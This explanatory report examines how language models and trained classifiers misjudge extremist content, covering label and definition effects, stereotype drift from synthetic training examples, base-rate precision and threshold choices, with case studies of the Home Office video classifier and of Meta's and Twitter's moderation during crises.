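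But a definition was much less effective at correcting mistakes the models had made when judging comments from the label name alone. When Casanova and colleagues gave the models better instructions or labelled examples, this corrected only 35 per cent of the wrong answers, and only 21 per cent of those given with more than 90 per cent confidence. The models' average confidence stayed between 85 and 91 per cent whether the definition was right or wrong for the task, so a platform can't find a badly chosen definition by looking for uncertain answers.

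Rewriting a rule on extremism will therefore probably change how many posts a model flags, but the model may still flag the peaceful posts that most resemble what it associates with extremism. The funeral photograph with an armed group's flag and the word *shaheed* is a likely example. Changing the label name to fit the rule would also be sensible. "Promotes violence against civilians" describes the draft rule far better than "extremism" does, and should make the model rely less on associations from its training, though no experiment described here has tested this change.

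### Applying one criterion at a time

Rules on terrorism often combine several criteria, such as what a post says, why its author said it and whether it gives practical help. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested whether models can distinguish between such criteria. One criterion covered offensive wording but exempted mild, joking or quoted uses. Another covered harmful intent but exempted reporting and criticism, and a third covered usable instructions for causing harm. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two open models applied each criterion separately to the same texts.

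The models tended to apply the wording criterion too broadly, often flagging jokes and quotations that it exempted. A model that made the same mistake when moderating terrorist content would flag a journalist for quoting a militant group's threat.

The models had the most trouble separating intent from instructions. In a collection of chatbot conversations, they gave the right verdict under both criteria for only 6 to 17 per cent of the texts on which the criteria called for different answers. Random guessing would get both right 25 per cent of the time. The models did worse because they often gave the same verdict under both criteria. One model, for example, flagged a question about how to get away with murder as containing usable instructions, although it contained none. On the three other collections, the models got both verdicts right for 22 to 53 per cent of such texts.

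Zhang and colleagues didn't have human labels for most of the texts, so they had another model, GPT-4.1, score each text on features such as its theme and the author's stance. They then used fixed formulas to convert the scores into the answers they treated as correct. On a sample of 200 texts, the majority view of five human annotators matched these answers 82 per cent of the time for wording, 84 per cent for intent and 98 per cent for instructions. The exact failure rates are therefore uncertain, but the confusion between intent and instructions is too large for errors in the answers alone to explain. None of the four collections was specifically about terrorism.

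Some companies use guard models, which are language models trained or prompted to judge whether text breaks a safety policy. Specialised training can make such a model less adaptable to a platform's own rules. In their study of Bluesky, Majumdar and colleagues found that Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, had an F1 of 0.14 on random posts, compared with 0.44 for the general model Meta built it from. Giving Llama Guard the full text of Bluesky's policy didn't close the gap.

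Majumdar and colleagues also had two general models cite the rules behind their verdicts on posts that Bluesky had already moderated. Each model cited only about half of the policy's 177 rules. Some of the others may not have applied to any of the posts, and a citation doesn't prove that a rule determined the verdict. Still, the models' citations differed much more on posts where their verdicts differed than on posts where their verdicts matched. Policy staff could use conflicting verdicts to find rules that need clearer wording.

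### Checking a model before it labels

Most of the useful checks compare a model's answers with each other, so a company can run them without human labels. They require a few hundred posts, many of them borderline, such as obituaries of fighters, reports of attacks, strike calls and separatist slogans. These checks don't replace a test for wrongful flags on political speech, which requires knowing the correct answer for each post.

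Staff can begin by having the model explain "extremism" in its own words and comparing the explanation with the category definition. Casanova and colleagues found that models whose explanations were closer to a definition tended to apply it more accurately, though the relationship was moderate. Staff can then have the model label the same posts using several versions of the prompt.

| Change to the prompt | Expected result | Likely problem otherwise |
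|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the definition | Almost no labels change | Labels depend on wording |
| Reverse the order of clauses or categories | Almost no labels change | Labels depend on layout |
| Use a competing definition | Far more labels change than after a paraphrase | The definition has little effect |
| Remove an exclusion | Only posts covered by that exclusion become violations | The model misapplies exclusions |
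| Replace "extremism" with "Category 7" | Almost no labels change | Labels depend on the name |

Suppose a paraphrase of the definition changes 40 of 400 labels. If a competing definition changes 44, the model is probably applying much the same idea of extremism under both definitions. If it changes 160, the definition is affecting the labels, although 40 changes from a paraphrase are still too many to ignore. To test whether the name "extremism" also affects the labels, engineers have to remove it everywhere, including from instructions and examples, which He and colleagues didn't do. If the model flags 60 posts under "extremism" and 35 under "Category 7", staff should read the posts it flagged only under "extremism".

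The model should label one post at a time. Mamaev and colleagues gave Sonnet up to 50 texts at once, and on the fake news task it sometimes gave every text in a batch the same label. When it labelled one of those batches again with the same prompt, all 50 labels changed.

The model also needs to be able to answer "cannot tell", and the company should record how often it does so. Under one definition of protest, Gemma labelled 9 per cent of the texts as protests and 63 per cent as indeterminate. If the researchers had required a yes or no answer, the share of protests could have been anywhere from 9 to 72 per cent, depending on how they converted the uncertain cases. A platform that treated "cannot tell" as "violating" would delete posts because they contain too little information. Under the draft rule, such posts would stay up and go to a reviewer.

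Where the company has human labels, staff should read five to ten posts from each common type of disagreement between those labels and the model's, as Tai and Li recommend. If the written rule clearly supports one label, the other is wrong, and staff should correct it if it is the human one. If the rule is ambiguous but its purpose is clear, policy staff can rewrite it. If the purpose is also unclear, they have to decide what the platform should ban, because changing the model can't settle that question.

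The company should rerun the checks whenever it changes the model. One of Tai and Li's revisions to the codebook on claims of credit raised F1 on the targeted category by 0.04 for Gemma but lowered it by 0.03 for Llama.

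## Synthetic training examples: how a definition drifts toward a stereotype

A language model can write training examples as well as label them. A large model, the teacher, produces posts that supposedly break the rule, and engineers use them to train a smaller and cheaper classifier, the student. The teacher's learned associations with extremism then shape both the posts and their labels. Definition drift is the resulting gap between a category's written definition and what the trained classifier responds to. For example, a classifier trained to enforce a rule against promoting violence might mainly detect the word "martyr".

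### Why developers generate examples

Real extremist texts are hard to find. *Beyond the pale* estimates, from a random sample of 200,000 web documents, that about one in 2,000 contains extremist narratives or hate speech. At that rate, a team would have to go through two million documents to find 1,000 examples. Some of the material is also illegal to hold. Under Britain's Terrorism Act 2000, people commit an offence if they collect information likely to be useful to a terrorist, unless they have a reasonable excuse, such as academic research.

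Handling such material can harm the people who label it. Casula (2024) notes in *Rise and Pitfalls of Synthetic Data for Abusive Language Detection* that an employee of a moderation contractor in Kenya sued Meta in 2022, alleging very low pay and widespread trauma among moderators. Privacy is another reason to avoid real posts. In one sample Casula checked, about half of the original posts were still online, and an annotator found 60 per cent of those by typing their text into a search engine. The loss of the other half is a problem for anyone who wants to reuse the dataset.

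Generated text is also very cheap. For *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had eight language models write roughly 791,000 short texts about 34 social groups. Excluding labelling, this took roughly $120 in fees and 40 hours of graphics-processor time.

### A game-chat classifier with 24 real examples

*ShriNep@EEUCA 2026* (Karki, Kafle and Ghimire, 2026) describes the team's entry in a competition to classify chat messages from the online game World of Tanks into six categories, ranging from non-toxic to extremism. Of the 42,959 training messages, 34,797 were non-toxic and only 24 were extremist, so the team generated another 100 extremist messages. About four-fifths of the extremism examples in the final training set were synthetic.

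The team extracted keywords from the 24 real messages, including slurs, "political references" and terms associated with radicalisation. It then used a language model, Grok, to expand the list with spelling variants and related words. Another model, Qwen2.5-14B, wrote short chat messages from a definition of extremism, and the finished messages contained words from the expanded list.

One odd example can have a large effect when there are only 24 messages to draw on. The competition's sample of an extremist message is a garbled line in capitals that mentions Russia, Nazis and what appear to be "lemmings" all on one side. Players use "lemmings" for teammates who all drive to the same part of the map, so this may well be a rude complaint about tactics. If "Russia" goes onto a keyword list because of a message like that, the next step can add related countries, leaders and wars, even though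 none of these words indicates support for violence.

The instructions to the generator also widened the category. The definition covered incitement, the glorification of hate groups, and the "promotion of radical ideologies", which need not be violent. The prompt then added references to real-world extremist movements, which players also make when they condemn those movements.

The non-toxic examples did little to correct this. Players coordinating a tank battle have few reasons to discuss politics, so their 34,797 messages included few examples of ordinary political argument, and the political keywords were probably much rarer in them than in the synthetic extremist messages. The team also took toxic comments from a second dataset, Jigsaw, for other categories, but left out that dataset's non-toxic comments because it already had plenty of non-toxic messages.

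The main system came seventh of 35 teams, with an F1 of 0.59 averaged over the six categories. Karki and colleagues report no separate result for extremism and acknowledge that their synthetic messages were cleaner than real game chat. Every version they tested included the 100 messages, so the results don't show whether those messages helped. The results also don't show how many political comments the system wrongly flagged.

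### What the teacher associates with extremism

Even without a keyword list, a teacher model generating an extremist post has to fill in who the extremist is, what they are angry about and which words they use. A definition of extremism rarely specifies these details, so the model draws them from associations in its training data.

The best-known evidence of such associations is a 2021 experiment, summarised in *MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026), in which Abid and colleagues had GPT-3 continue the phrase "Two Muslims walked into a". About 66 per cent of the continuations were violent. When the model had to complete an analogy about Muslims, it used "terrorist" 23 per cent of the time. The association was far stronger than for any other religious group tested.

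The strength of the association in current models is less clear. *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Mitigating Cultural Bias Against Arabs and Muslims* (2025) reviews studies that tried to reduce the problem, mostly published between 2022 and 2024. Half of them used GPT-3.5, and the other models included GPT-3, GPT-4, BERT and Llama. Mohammad and Sheikh report anti-Muslim bias in six newer models, but they label the numbers in their main results table "illustrative placeholders", so their paper can't serve as a replication.

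A teacher model may also stereotype a different group. In *Beyond the pale*, language models searched web documents for extremism, and an expert read 30 of the texts they selected. None was jihadist, and nine of the ten that the expert judged extremist were right-wing. The models were finding texts rather than writing them, but the result is a reason not to assume that every model will produce the same stereotype as GPT-3. To identify its own teacher's stereotype, a company would have to read a sample of the output and count how many of the generated extremists belong to, or claim to speak for, each group.

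### Lost variety

Generated posts tend to resemble one another, which makes it easier for a student model to rely on a few features. Kazemi, Natarajan Kalaivendan and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic vs. Gold*, measured the effect on software that detects cyberbullying among children, whose real messages are difficult to collect. They trained BERT, a small language model, on either real or generated conversations and tested it on 439 real messages.

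| Source of the training messages | Accuracy on real messages |
|---|---|
| Real conversations | 81.5% |
| Llama | 75.8% |
| GPT-4o | 70.4% |
| Grok | 54.2% |

The generated sets in the table were twice the size of the real one. Calling every message harmless would have scored 69.7 per cent, so the examples from GPT-4o barely helped and those from Grok made the results worse. GPT-4o was still the most accurate of the three at labelling real messages, so a model that recognises bullying well doesn't necessarily write realistic examples of it. About 350 real messages were roughly as useful for training as 1,750 from Llama.

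The student models often scored above 90 per cent on generated messages held back for checking, while accuracy on the equivalent real messages was usually below 83 per cent. Kazemi and colleagues take this gap as a sign that the generated messages were less diverse. A developer who had only synthetic data would have seen only the higher figure.

Rewriting real posts can preserve more of their variety, but it can also change which words distinguish the categories. Casula used Llama 2 to paraphrase a collection of abusive and harmless posts. The ten words most characteristic of the abusive originals included several swear words, along with "Trump" and "covid". The list for the paraphrases had no swear words, probably because developers had trained Llama 2 to avoid them. It still included "Trump" and "COVID" and now also "Biden", so the abusive label had become more closely tied to the subject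 of the post.

A classifier trained on the paraphrases still scored 0.78 on real posts from the same collection, as did one trained on the originals. The paraphrases also had a more varied vocabulary by one measure. A developer who checked only these two results would have missed the change in the list. Casula found it only by looking at the words themselves.

### Easy negatives and the word "martyr"

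If the permitted posts in the training data, called negatives, are about football and recipes, a student model can separate them from the extremist posts by subject alone.

Suppose a teacher writes 5,000 posts promoting terrorism, and 70 per cent of them contain the word "martyr". Engineers add 5,000 permitted posts, of which 2 per cent contain it. The word is therefore 35 times as common in the positives. For a student that knows nothing else about a post, the chance that a post containing "martyr" breaks the rule is

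P(violation | "martyr") = a ÷ (a + b)

where a is the share of positives that contain the word and b is the share of negatives that do. The formula holds because there are equal numbers of each. Here it gives 0.70 ÷ 0.72, or 97 per cent. A family that publishes a peaceful obituary with the word in it would get that score, although the written definition may expressly allow mourning.

Adding more negative examples that contain the word lowers the score. The last column uses the thresholds from the example of the student's funeral photograph, where the system sent posts to a reviewer at 0.7 and deleted them at 0.95.

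| Negatives containing "martyr" | Score from that word alone | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 97% | Automatic deletion |
| 10% | 88% | Human review |
| 25% | 74% | Human review |
| 50% | 58% | No action |
| 70% | 50% | No action |

A real classifier would use the rest of the post too. If "condolences" appeared in 10 per cent of the negatives and 1 per cent of the positives, and the two words occurred independently within each group, an obituary containing both would score 78 per cent. It would avoid automatic deletion but still have to wait for a reviewer. This works only if the negatives include enough posts containing "condolences" for the student to learn from.

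Testing the student on more synthetic posts from the same source would not reveal the problem. If the student flagged every post containing "martyr", it would wrongly flag only 2 per cent of the synthetic negatives. But during a war, 15 per cent of a community's permitted posts might contain the word, and the student would wrongly flag all of them.

### When the filter shares the teacher's assumptions

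Developers usually filter generated posts before training on them, often with another model. This removes a lot of nonsense but does little to catch bad associations that both models share. The filter may keep an angry separatist leaflet that the generating model wrongly presented as extremist, and reject a politely worded call for violence because it doesn't look extreme enough.

Suppose a teacher model generates 1,000 posts labelled extremist, of which 300 are really peaceful dissent. A filter that keeps all the genuinely extremist posts and rejects 80 per cent of the mislabelled ones leaves 60 errors among 760 posts, or 8 per cent. A filter built on the same assumptions as the teacher might reject only 20 per cent of the mislabelled posts, leaving 240 errors among 940, or 26 per cent.

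*Beyond the pale* provides some evidence from real documents. Before the expert read the 30 texts, Gemma 4 had classified them as extremist, and GPT-4o mini, a model from a different company, had given them the same label.

| Expert's judgement | Texts |
|---|---|
| Extremist | 10 |
| Hate speech without extremist narratives | 6 |
| News report about extremists or terrorists | 4 |
| Partisan or violent, but without extremist narratives | 4 |
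| Political text from outside the West, unclear without local context | 4 |
| Makes extreme ideas seem mainstream | 1 |
| Unproblematic | 1 |

The unproblematic text argued against extremism. Thirty texts are too few for precise rates, and some of the hate speech would break other platform rules. But if engineers had used all 30 as positive examples of extremism, they would have trained the student model on four news reports and possibly on several ordinary arguments about politics in other countries.

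Adding judges helps up to a point. Zhang, Yang and colleagues used six, four of which had also generated texts for the collection. They first tested the judges on posts that people had labelled. Of the posts that GPT-4o mini called hateful, 38 per cent were ones that people had not labelled hateful. That share fell to 26 per cent when at least four of the six judges had to call a post hateful, and to 15 per cent when all six had to, but the panel then found less than a third of the hateful posts.

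### What the student inherits

*Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (Lu and Smith, 2025) tested how errors in one model's labels affect a second model trained on them. The "teachers", Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, labelled real texts, and the "student", another small language model called RoBERTa, was trained on those labels. On film reviews, the student did almost as well with the teachers' labels as with human ones. On tweets containing hate speech or merely offensive language, its F1 score averaged over the categories fell from 75 with human labels to 57 with the larger teacher's labels. Both the teachers and their students did worst on the rarer categories, and extremism is nearly always a rare category.

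The student's predictions also became less stable. When it was trained on human labels to classify political positions in party manifestos, 82 per cent of its predictions stayed the same across five training runs. With labels from the larger teacher, only 30 per cent did, so retraining the same classifier could change the prediction for most of the texts.

Lu and Smith divide the student's expected error into two parts:

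student's error = gap between the truth and the teacher + gap between the teacher and the student

More examples from the same teacher reduce only the second gap, which would explain why their students stopped improving early as the data grew. Random mistakes would do less harm, as with human reviewers, but *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) examined 37 labelling tasks and found that language models' errors don't behave like random noise. If a teacher regularly mislabels separatist slogans as extremism, generating more examples will repeat the error.

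Much better teachers are now available, and they should narrow the first gap. Lu and Smith also point out that labelling real texts avoids another source of error, because texts written by a teacher can differ from what people actually post. The cyberbullying results fit this. Students trained on real messages with generated labels reached 79.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 75.8 per cent for those trained on the best fully generated set.

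Some teacher models explain their labels, and these explanations can lead the student model to rely on keywords. In the game-chat system, Qwen2.5-14B wrote explanations for 5,000 training messages, each identifying toxic words and inferring the player's intent. One explanation gave a Polish swear word and "uninstall" as the reasons a message counted as an insult. Such explanations would help a student model detect swearing, but they could mislead it about political terms, whose meaning depends more on the rest of the message.

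### Evidence that generated examples help

*PersonaHate* provides the strongest evidence that synthetic examples don't necessarily produce a stereotype. Zhang, Yang and colleagues chose 2,285 descriptions of imaginary speakers, some based on hateful posts from the message board 4chan and others on a general collection. Each of the eight models wrote in these speakers' voices about the 34 groups, including Muslims, immigrants and women. The average distance between texts was 0.58 with the speakers, compared with 0.42 when the researchers simply asked one model for hostile text, where 0 means the texts are identical.

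Student models trained on the resulting examples improved on four outside test collections. Average F1 for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 71 to 78. Smaller models already trained on real hate speech gained between half a point and four points on average, although some did worse on particular collections. Human evaluators agreed with 87 per cent of the labels and considered only 3 per cent of the 4chan-based speakers stereotypical.

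Variety appears to have helped independently of quantity. With 10,000 training examples in each case, increasing the number of groups from five to 34, or the number of generators from one to eight, raised average F1 by two to seven points. The range is wide because the paper's text and table give different figures. In another comparison, F1 for hate speech about Muslims was 71 when a student model trained only on examples about Muslims and 87 when it trained on all 34 groups. But the second training set was more than 30 times larger, so the gain can't be attributed entirely to the wider range of groups.

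The way the researchers chose the harmless examples may matter even more for political speech. They had every speaker express both positive and negative views of every group, then took equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts about each group. The word "Muslim" should have been about as common in the harmless texts as in the hateful ones, so a student could not have relied on it to tell them apart. The bottom row of the table corresponds to this approach in the "martyr" example.

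These results concern hate speech, which has an identifiable target, and the tests did not measure wrongful flags on peaceful dissent. The test posts closest to political speech were about the 2021 riot at the US Capitol. After Llama was trained on 540 generated examples covering six recent topics, its F1 score on the Capitol posts rose from 55 to 74. That improvement could come from fewer missed violations, fewer wrongful flags or both.

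Casula's results were less consistent. Generated examples could help a classifier recognise hate against groups that were rare in the original data, but the effect varied from group to group. On their own, generated examples were less effective than the much simpler method of making small automatic edits to existing posts.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies measures the whole process, from a written definition of extremism through the generated examples to the share of peaceful dissent that the student model wrongly flags. They cover separate steps, mostly in hate speech and cyberbullying, and some use models that are now old. The evidence makes drift a realistic risk, but it doesn't show how common or how large it is in extremism classifiers.

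Researchers could use one definition to train several student models, one on real posts labelled by people and the others on examples generated by different teacher models. They would then run all the students on the same real obituaries, strike calls, separatist speeches and news reports, correctly labelled by people who know the languages. If a student trained on generated posts flagged 6 per cent of this material and the one trained on real posts flagged 2 per cent, the difference would directly measure the harm. Repeating the test with and without each filter or keyword list would help to locate the source of the harm.

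### Keeping the examples close to the definition

The most direct remedy is to pair each extremist example with a peaceful one that uses the same names, symbols and strong language. If a generated post celebrates the bombing of a bus and calls the bomber a martyr, its partner could mourn a bystander killed in the attack as a martyr. A post urging people to attack a parliament could go with one that furiously demands the parliament's dissolution. Good subjects for the peaceful posts include those the category definition excludes, such as strikes, boycotts and prisoners' rights.

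Engineers can check the pairs by counting words. For each common word or phrase, they divide its frequency in the positives by its frequency in the negatives, then read examples containing those with the highest ratios. A high ratio is fine for a phrase that gives instructions for an attack, but for "martyr", the name of a region or an ordinary religious greeting, it means the negatives are too easy. Pairing makes training harder, and the student may catch fewer real violations until it has enough examples of what distinguishes them from the negatives.

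Developers can use real texts for the peaceful examples. They generate extremist posts because real ones are scarce, sometimes illegal and unpleasant to read, but these problems don't apply to obituaries, union notices or party programmes. Real texts also contain idioms and odd spellings that a teacher model tends to leave out. If privacy rules out private people's posts, a company can use material from newspapers, parties and campaign groups, or pay people to write examples.

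Local writers are especially valuable in languages that the teacher model handles poorly. *Hate Speech Detection in Limited Data Contexts using Synthetic Data Generation* (2023) generated examples in Hindi and Vietnamese. The Vietnamese examples were better, although Hindi has far more speakers, and the study concluded that people still needed to manage drift and evaluate the results. Writers who know a community can supply the phrases its members use at funerals and protests, and can spot generated posts that no real member would write. A company can ask them for peaceful posts only, so that they don't have to invent propaganda. In countries that punish dissent, the company should also keep their names out of the dataset.

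Language models can still help write test cases. HateCheck, an established set of tests for hate speech detectors, uses templates that often produce generic, simple sentences. *GPT-HateCheck* (Jin, Wanner and Shvets, 2024) used language models to write more varied and realistic cases, and crowd workers rated their quality highly. The same approach could produce many versions of a peaceful post that quotes a threat or names a banned group, as long as people who know the context confirm that each version is peaceful.

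The final check should use only real posts labeled by people. Engineers should remove any that also appear in the training data, a precaution Karki and colleagues acknowledge they didn't take with their 100 messages. They should also train a second version of the student without the synthetic examples and run both versions on the same posts. If the synthetic examples help the student find 12 more violations but make it wrongly flag 200 more obituaries, the company can rewrite or discard them before deploying the classifier.

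## Setting the threshold when real extremist content is rare

After training a classifier, engineers have to set its threshold. A lower one catches more violating posts but also flags more permitted ones. Permitted posts outnumber terrorist ones so heavily that flagging even a tiny fraction of them can produce more wrong flags than there are real violations.

### From error rates to precision

Suppose a share b of N posts breaks the rule, and the classifier has recall r and a false positive rate f. It correctly flags N × b × r posts and wrongly flags N × (1 − b) × f. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives the precision, and N cancels out:

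precision = (b × r) ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

If 100 of a million posts break the rule, a classifier with 90 per cent recall and a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent catches 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other 999,900 posts, or about 1,000. Only 90 of the roughly 1,090 flags are correct, a precision of about 8 per cent.

| False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
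|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth raises precision to 47 per cent. Improving recall hardly helps, since catching all 100 violations at the original false positive rate would give a precision of only 9 per cent. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate must be about as low as b × r, which here is nine wrong flags per 100,000 permitted posts.

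Engineers can lower the false positive rate by raising the threshold, but the system will miss more violations. If a higher threshold cut the false positive rate to 0.01 per cent and recall to 60 per cent, the system would wrongly flag 900 fewer permitted posts and miss 30 more violations. That might be a good trade if the 30 missed posts were slogans, but not if they were instructions for making bombs.

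Sending flagged posts to a reviewer helps if the reviewer doesn't make the same mistakes as the software. At the original threshold, a reviewer who confirmed 95 per cent of the real violations and 5 per cent of the permitted posts among those flagged would leave about 86 correct removals and 50 wrong ones, a precision of 63 per cent. If the reviewer caught as many violations but mistook condolences for praise, and so confirmed half the permitted posts, there would be 500 wrong removals and a precision of 15 per cent.

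### The Home Office's video classifier

In February 2018 the British government announced software for detecting videos by Daesh, another name for ISIS. According to the Home Office's *New technology revealed to help fight terrorist content online*, it could detect 94 per cent of Daesh propaganda "with 99.995% accuracy". *Flagging extremist content online* (2018), by the developer ASI Data Science, now called Faculty, explains that 94 per cent is the recall and 99.995 per cent is the true negative rate, the share of harmless videos that the software leaves alone. The false positive rate is therefore 0.005 per cent, or 50 in every million harmless videos.

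The Home Office wrote that only 50 of a million randomly selected videos would need human review. That figure includes only videos flagged by mistake. The share of flags that are correct depends on how many of the million are Daesh videos, which the government didn't estimate.

| Daesh videos per million | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| 10 | 9 | 50 | 16% |
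| 100 | 94 | 50 | 65% |
| 1,000 | 940 | 50 | 95% |

The false positive rate of 0.005 per cent is very low, but it amounts to only about five wrongly flagged files out of the roughly 100,000 that Faculty tested. With so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16 to 117 per million. Faculty also chose the threshold using the results of this same test, which tends to make a classifier look slightly better than it is.

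Faculty didn't describe the harmless videos in the test. If they were mostly music and sport, the result is weak evidence of how the model would treat news reports or war crimes archives that include ISIS footage. The task was also unusually narrow, because the developers trained the model on more than 1,000 videos from a single group.

Faculty calculated that a site with five million uploads a day would have 250 videos wrongly flagged each day, few enough for one analyst to check. But the Home Office also wanted platforms to build the software into their upload process and stop most propaganda before it reached the internet. If a platform blocked videos without waiting for the analyst, it would wrongly block more than 91,000 a year at that rate.

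### Extremist opinions are harder to separate

Detecting extremist opinions is harder than detecting a single group's videos. The study *Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism* detected terrorist quotations more reliably than extremist ones. Three people sorted its 839 quotations into 681 centrist, 130 extremist and 28 terrorist. They defined an extremist as someone with "vocal opposition to fundamental values including democracy", whether or not the person supported violence.

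When one model had to label each quotation centrist, extremist or terrorist, it labelled only 47 per cent of the extremist quotations correctly and called another 43 per cent terrorist. It also labelled 24 per cent of the centrist quotations extremist or terrorist. A government or platform using this model would therefore have treated many people who had only expressed extreme opinions as terrorists, which matters if it treats terrorists more severely than extremists.

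The model did much better when it only had to separate terrorist quotations from all others, wrongly flagging about 5 per cent of the others. But if 100 statements in a million were terrorist ones, a model with that error rate and 97 per cent recall would flag 97 of them correctly and about 50,000 other statements wrongly, so only 0.2 per cent of its flags would be correct. To catch every terrorist quotation, the model had to wrongly flag 10 per cent of the others.

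The researchers proposed using the system to alert security analysts to individuals, so a wrong flag could put a person under scrutiny rather than get a post removed. They suggested tracking each person's statements over time, which should be more reliable than judging a single quotation.

These results come from a small and fairly old experiment. Although the paper appeared in 2025, its copyright notice is from 2020–2021 and the experiment used a text encoder from 2018. Newer models should do better, but they would need a false positive rate roughly 500 times lower to reach 50 per cent precision on those million statements.

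### Meta's lower threshold for Palestinian comments

After the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023, hateful comments surged on Instagram, and Meta deliberately accepted more wrong flags. *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023), a Wall Street Journal story, describes how managers made the automatic filters stricter, then tightened them again for the Palestinian territories alone. US Senator Elizabeth Warren cited the story's thresholds in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg that December. Meta normally hid a comment if its software was at least 80 per cent certain that the comment broke the rules. It cut this threshold to 40 per cent across much of the Middle East, and then to 25 per cent for the Palestinian territories.

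If the scores are accurate probabilities, a threshold implies a judgement about the relative harm of the two kinds of error. Let W be the harm of hiding a permitted comment and M the harm of leaving a violating one visible. Hiding a comment with probability p of breaking the rules makes sense when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × W. The break-even point is the threshold:

τ = W ÷ (W + M)

| Threshold | Implied harm of hiding a permitted comment | Chance that a comment exactly at the threshold is permitted |
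|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 times that of leaving up a violating one | 20% |
| 40% | Two-thirds | 60% |
| 25% | One-third | 75% |

By this measure, Meta gave a permitted Palestinian comment one-twelfth of its usual weight. The last cut to the threshold, from 40 to 25 per cent, hid more comments, and between 60 and 75 per cent of those would have been permitted. The permitted share of all hidden comments would have been lower, because many would have scored well above the threshold.

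Meta gave several reasons for using a lower threshold in the Palestinian territories. Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* reports a five- to tenfold increase in comments in Israel, Lebanon and the Palestinian territories. The 40 per cent threshold had worked well in Israel, Lebanon, Syria and Egypt, but violent content kept coming from the Palestinian territories. A spokesperson said more comments there broke the rules, so Meta needed a lower threshold to get the same results as elsewhere. Warren's letter quotes the Journal, which described such steps as temporary emergency measures that Meta had also used in other wars and during the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol.

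Aiming for the same results limits how much abuse readers see, but it gives people who write permitted comments different risks of having them hidden. If the scores were equally reliable everywhere, Meta would hide a Palestinian's comment with a 30 per cent chance of breaking the rules but leave up an Israeli's comment with the same chance. Meta's choice would be easier to defend if its software gave abusive comments in Palestinian Arabic scores that were too low, because a lower threshold would correct for this. The Journal reports that the software struggled with the dialect, but that could also have raised the scores of harmless comments. Checking a sample of hidden comments from each area would show which happened, but the published accounts include no such check. Some of Meta's Muslim employees objected internally, and one wrote that the company's words and actions seemed "completely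 opposed".

Meta also told its Oversight Board that it had lowered the thresholds for removing posts from Israel and Gaza, in all languages. The Board lists four affected policies, which cover graphic violence, hate speech, incitement, and bullying and harassment, but not the policy on terrorist groups. The episode is therefore evidence of how a platform sets thresholds in a crisis rather than of errors by an extremism classifier. The Board noted that the change made wrongful removals more likely and that Meta had not reversed it by 11 December.

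The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* (2023) concerns a video that Meta removed during this period. The video showed dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near the hospital in Gaza, and its caption condemned the attack. Meta's software removed it under the graphic violence policy, then automatically rejected the user's appeal because its classifiers indicated "a high confidence level" that the post broke the rules. The lower threshold may not have caused the removal, since the software could have removed a post with such a high score under the normal settings too.

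The Oversight Board accepted that a crisis can justify temporary restrictions, but not the removal of graphic footage that people share to draw attention to possible war crimes. In another decision, it overturned Meta's removal of a video from the Hamas attack in which a woman begs her kidnappers not to kill her. The Board said the caption urged people to watch the video to understand the horror of that day. Meta's mistakes affected people documenting the suffering of both Israelis and Palestinians.

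Human Rights Watch's *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023) documents 1,050 removals and other restrictions from October and November 2023, of which 1,049 affected peaceful support for Palestine. The organisation asked the public for cases and cautions that those it received may not represent moderation as a whole. The posts came from more than 60 countries and most were in English, so the lower threshold for the Palestinian territories probably explains few of the restrictions.

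### Whose errors Twitter would accept

A company may also tolerate more errors that affect people with little influence over it. Vice's *Why Won't Twitter Treat White Supremacy Like ISIS?* describes a Twitter staff meeting in March 2019 at which an employee asked why the company had largely removed ISIS propaganda but not white supremacist content. A colleague who worked on machine learning replied that aggressive filters for ISIS also caught innocent accounts, such as Arabic-language broadcasters, and that society generally accepted this. In separate discussions that Vice verified, he said that equally aggressive filters for white supremacist content could catch Republican politicians, which society would not accept.

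Twitter said this account of its policies and enforcement was inaccurate, and Vice found no sign that it was official policy. Vice's report is good evidence of how one knowledgeable employee understood the trade-off, but not of a decision by Twitter's management.

There is also a technical explanation. J.M. Berger, who had studied ISIS and white nationalists on Twitter, told Vice that ISIS had distinctive branding, tight networks and few supporters, while white nationalists had inconsistent branding, looser networks and many sympathisers. A filter for white nationalism would therefore probably have a higher false positive rate than one for ISIS at the same recall, and a company that cared equally about every user would have reason to set a higher threshold for it. Berger also expected action against white nationalists to be more controversial, because they were closer to political power in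 the United States and Europe.

Comparing the filters' errors would help separate these explanations. If each filter wrongly suspended 50 accounts for every 1,000 it suspended correctly, and Twitter accepted this for broadcasters but not for politicians, then its decision would have depended on whose accounts were affected. Publishing only a combined error rate would hide this, which is one reason to measure errors on political speech separately.

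### What happened when Meta raised its thresholds

Meta moved in the opposite direction in January 2025. Along with the higher confidence requirements Zuckerberg announced, it limited automatic searches mainly to illegal and high-severity violations. For less serious ones, it would rely more on user reports, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). Meta estimated that 10 to 20 per cent of the millions of removals it made each day in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding action against large spam attacks. EFF welcomed the admission that automation had caused many errors, but hoped Meta would apply the changes to everyone and not just to controversial American topics.

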